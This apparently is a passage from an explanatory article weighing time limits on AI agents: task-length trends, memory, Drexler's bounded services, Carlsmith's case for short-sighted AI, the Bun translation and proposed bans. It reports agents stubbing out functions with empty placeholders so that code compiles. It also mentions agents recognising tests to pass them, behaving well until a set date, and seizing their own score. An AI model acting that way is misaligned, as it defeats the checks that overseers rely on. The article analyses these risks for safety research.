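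By May 2026, METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives new estimates from a set of tests that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's trend under different assumptions. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

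Agents do less well on the work that companies give them. OpenAI's agents complete, without further help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A company needs a higher success rate to rely on an agent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's trend to 1 September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The gap falls to 33 times when Naam compares the same models.

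A cap of a few hours would therefore do little to hinder most of the work that companies can now confidently hand over to agents. It will hinder more work if task lengths keep doubling. Since the longest safe run also gets shorter as agents become more capable, developers would have to shorten the cap just as it began to hinder more work.

Some projects already run for much longer than a few hours. In May 2026 agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of a Claude model for 11 days as they translated 535,496 lines, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but anyone can inspect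 the resulting program.

### Why developers want memory and long tasks

The simplest reason is that customers will pay for long jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Carlsmith expects businesses with long-term plans to add to this demand.

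Memory matters for long tasks that don't consist of separate short ones. METR contrasts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, which a thousand people could share, with debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that loses its memory halfway through may repeat a repair that has already failed.

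Memory also lets an agent become familiar with a workplace. METR compares its agents with a new employee or a freelancer, because its tasks need little background knowledge. A long-serving employee knows which customer always pays late and why nobody touches a certain file. An agent that starts afresh every two hours can know such things only if someone has written them down.

### The case for short tasks

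The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A city that wanted a bridge could use one service to propose designs, another to test them and a third to estimate costs. People would choose the design, and no service would need a lasting goal about the bridge. Drexler wrote before language models could do such varied work, and he expected many specialised systems. Developers today often give the separate roles to copies of one general model, which brings back the risk that the copies will cooperate.

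Carlsmith argues more narrowly that much AI safety research does not seem to require a model that cares about the distant future. Examples include finding bugs, running short experiments, attacking a system to test its security, and writing papers that people review soon afterwards.

One objection to time limits is that the most important job may be both long and beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, suggest that safety may depend on some large act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. Perhaps only a powerful AI that optimised for distant results, the kind they most fear, could carry it out.

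Carlsmith replies that recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and have no idea how. A short-sighted AI suggests a next step and cares only about the score you give that step. If you can tell good steps from bad ones, it scores best by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. You reach a distant goal that you couldn't have reached alone, although the AI never cared about it. The reply also assumes that the AI isn't powerful enough to take control of its own score.

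The argument is weakest where people can't recognise a good step. Carlsmith notes that an AI might then learn to propose plans that look good but fail, though that is still better than plans designed for a takeover. He also worries that someone could easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into a long-term planner, and that developers who train for long-term goals directly might outcompete those who don't.

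METR's latest tests suggest that some short tasks also require judgement that current models lack. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a kind of safety research, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer run would not obviously help with either task. Poor judgement may currently be the main obstacle to this part of safety research, so a time limit would prevent less useful work than the length of the work suggests.

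### What gets lost between the pieces

The Bun project took 11 days, but it resembles Drexler's proposal more than that length suggests, because Sumner gave each agent a small task, such as translating one of 1,448 files. One agent wrote the new version, two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents to use in place of a shared memory.

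Separate memories helped in code review. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that would release the same piece of computer memory twice, an error that can crash a program. New auditors may likewise notice old problems because they haven't already accepted the explanation for them.

But only Sumner was responsible for the whole project. When told to get every part of the program to compile (pass the computer's first check for errors), agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which completed the step but defeated its purpose. Sumner noticed this and told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Agents that shared a copy of the files also disrupted one another's unfinished work, until Sumner told them not to use the commands that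 caused this.

One mistake remained after the translation was finished. An agent had set a storage limit to a temporary value and left a note that a later phase would supply the right one, but none did. The program could then hold only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, too few for some real projects. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A single agent with a perfect memory might have made those errors too, so the total overstates how many came from dividing the work.

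Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a 40-hour job in one run, and that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour. If operators divide the job into 20 two-hour runs, each run succeeds about 97 percent of the time, but the chance that all 20 succeed is still 50 percent. Dividing the job helps only if someone checks each piece and repeats it when it fails. It also creates 19 handovers, and something essential might get lost at any of them. The table assumes that the checks catch every mistake within a run, that operators repeat a failed run only once, and that nobody notices a loss at a handover.

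| Chance that a handover loses something essential | One long run | 20 short runs, no checks | 20 short runs, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 2% | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 19% | 37% |

With checks, the short runs do better as long as fewer than about 3.5 percent of handovers lose something essential. But if each new agent spends ten minutes reading notes, the handovers add just over three hours to the job.

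Real agents probably gain less from a second try. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second try helps only on the tasks with mixed results. A different model might succeed where the first one always fails, but it would have no familiarity with the work.

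Translating Bun was also unusually easy to check. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the test suite made more than a million checks. Work is similarly easy to check in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs, including one of 16,000 lines. METR counts some MirrorCode tasks as weeks of human work. Ordinary office work seldom comes with such clear standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

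### Proposals to restrict long-term planners

Some researchers think certain agents are too dangerous to build, however useful. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them. The proposal would presumably allow Michael Cohen's own agent in the sealed room, because it plans only to the end of its episode.

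The reason for the proposal is that agents are hard to test, since they may recognise a test and behave well to pass it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a fixed date after its release. No test before that date would reveal the problem.

The article in *Science* has attracted academic interest, but at least one leading developer, OpenAI, is moving in the opposite direction with its plan for an automated researcher. A ban would sacrifice more useful work than any cap or reset, since it would rule out a whole class of systems, including ones that might have been safe. Regulators would also have to determine how far ahead an agent plans, which developers themselves can't yet measure well.

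*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes regulating agents by how much they do autonomously. This is easier to observe, because regulators can check records of how many actions an agent took before a person approved anything. They would still have to decide what to count. In the Bun project, each agent did a small job, but the system as a whole ran for 11 days under a supervisor who couldn't have read every line as it was written.

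### What each limit costs

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to find a fault that makes its booking system fail about once a day. Each kind of time limit would hinder the search differently.

| Limit | What the hospital loses |
|---|---|
| Two-hour runs | Most runs end before the fault appears |
| Memory cleared after each run | Later runs may retry repairs that have already failed |
| Access that expires every two hours | The agent waits whenever nobody is free to renew it |
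| An objective that counts only today's result | The agent may choose a repair that fails next month |

The hospital can reduce the first two losses by keeping good records. A simple program could watch for the fault and, when it appears, start a new run, and a person could check the notes before passing them on. The loss is greater when useful knowledge is hard to write down, and the same is true when a term limit removes an experienced official.

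Expiring access is often the limit that loses the least work, because the agent can keep its memory and continue working. Software companies already use it for ordinary programs. GitHub, for example, has long issued some access tokens (a kind of temporary password) that expire after an hour. The time lost depends mainly on who renews the access. If a program renews it automatically, the hospital loses almost no time, but the agent keeps its power for as long as the run lasts. Expiry then mainly protects against stolen passwords and those that somebody forgets to cancel. If a person has to approve each renewal, a 40-hour job with two-hour access needs 19 renewals. At three minutes each, they take about an hour of that person's time, and the agent may also lose time waiting overnight for approval.

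The hospital could avoid most of this delay by renewing harmless access automatically and requiring approval only for dangerous actions. For example, the agent could read error reports all week but would need permission each time it changed the live booking system. People who approve dozens of routine requests may stop reading them, so sending them fewer requests could also lead them to check each one more carefully.

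A short-sighted objective can sacrifice more useful work than any other limit, and better notes or quicker approvals won't recover that work. Under MONA, an agent gives up good strategies if its overseer can't see their value. Carlsmith points out that developers also want models to care about some distant harms. A model should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years, and it shouldn't finish today's task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century from now. Carlsmith thinks people could guard against such harms by working out for themselves what a model's proposals would lead to. In the hospital, somebody other than the agent would have to ask whether the repair will still work next month.
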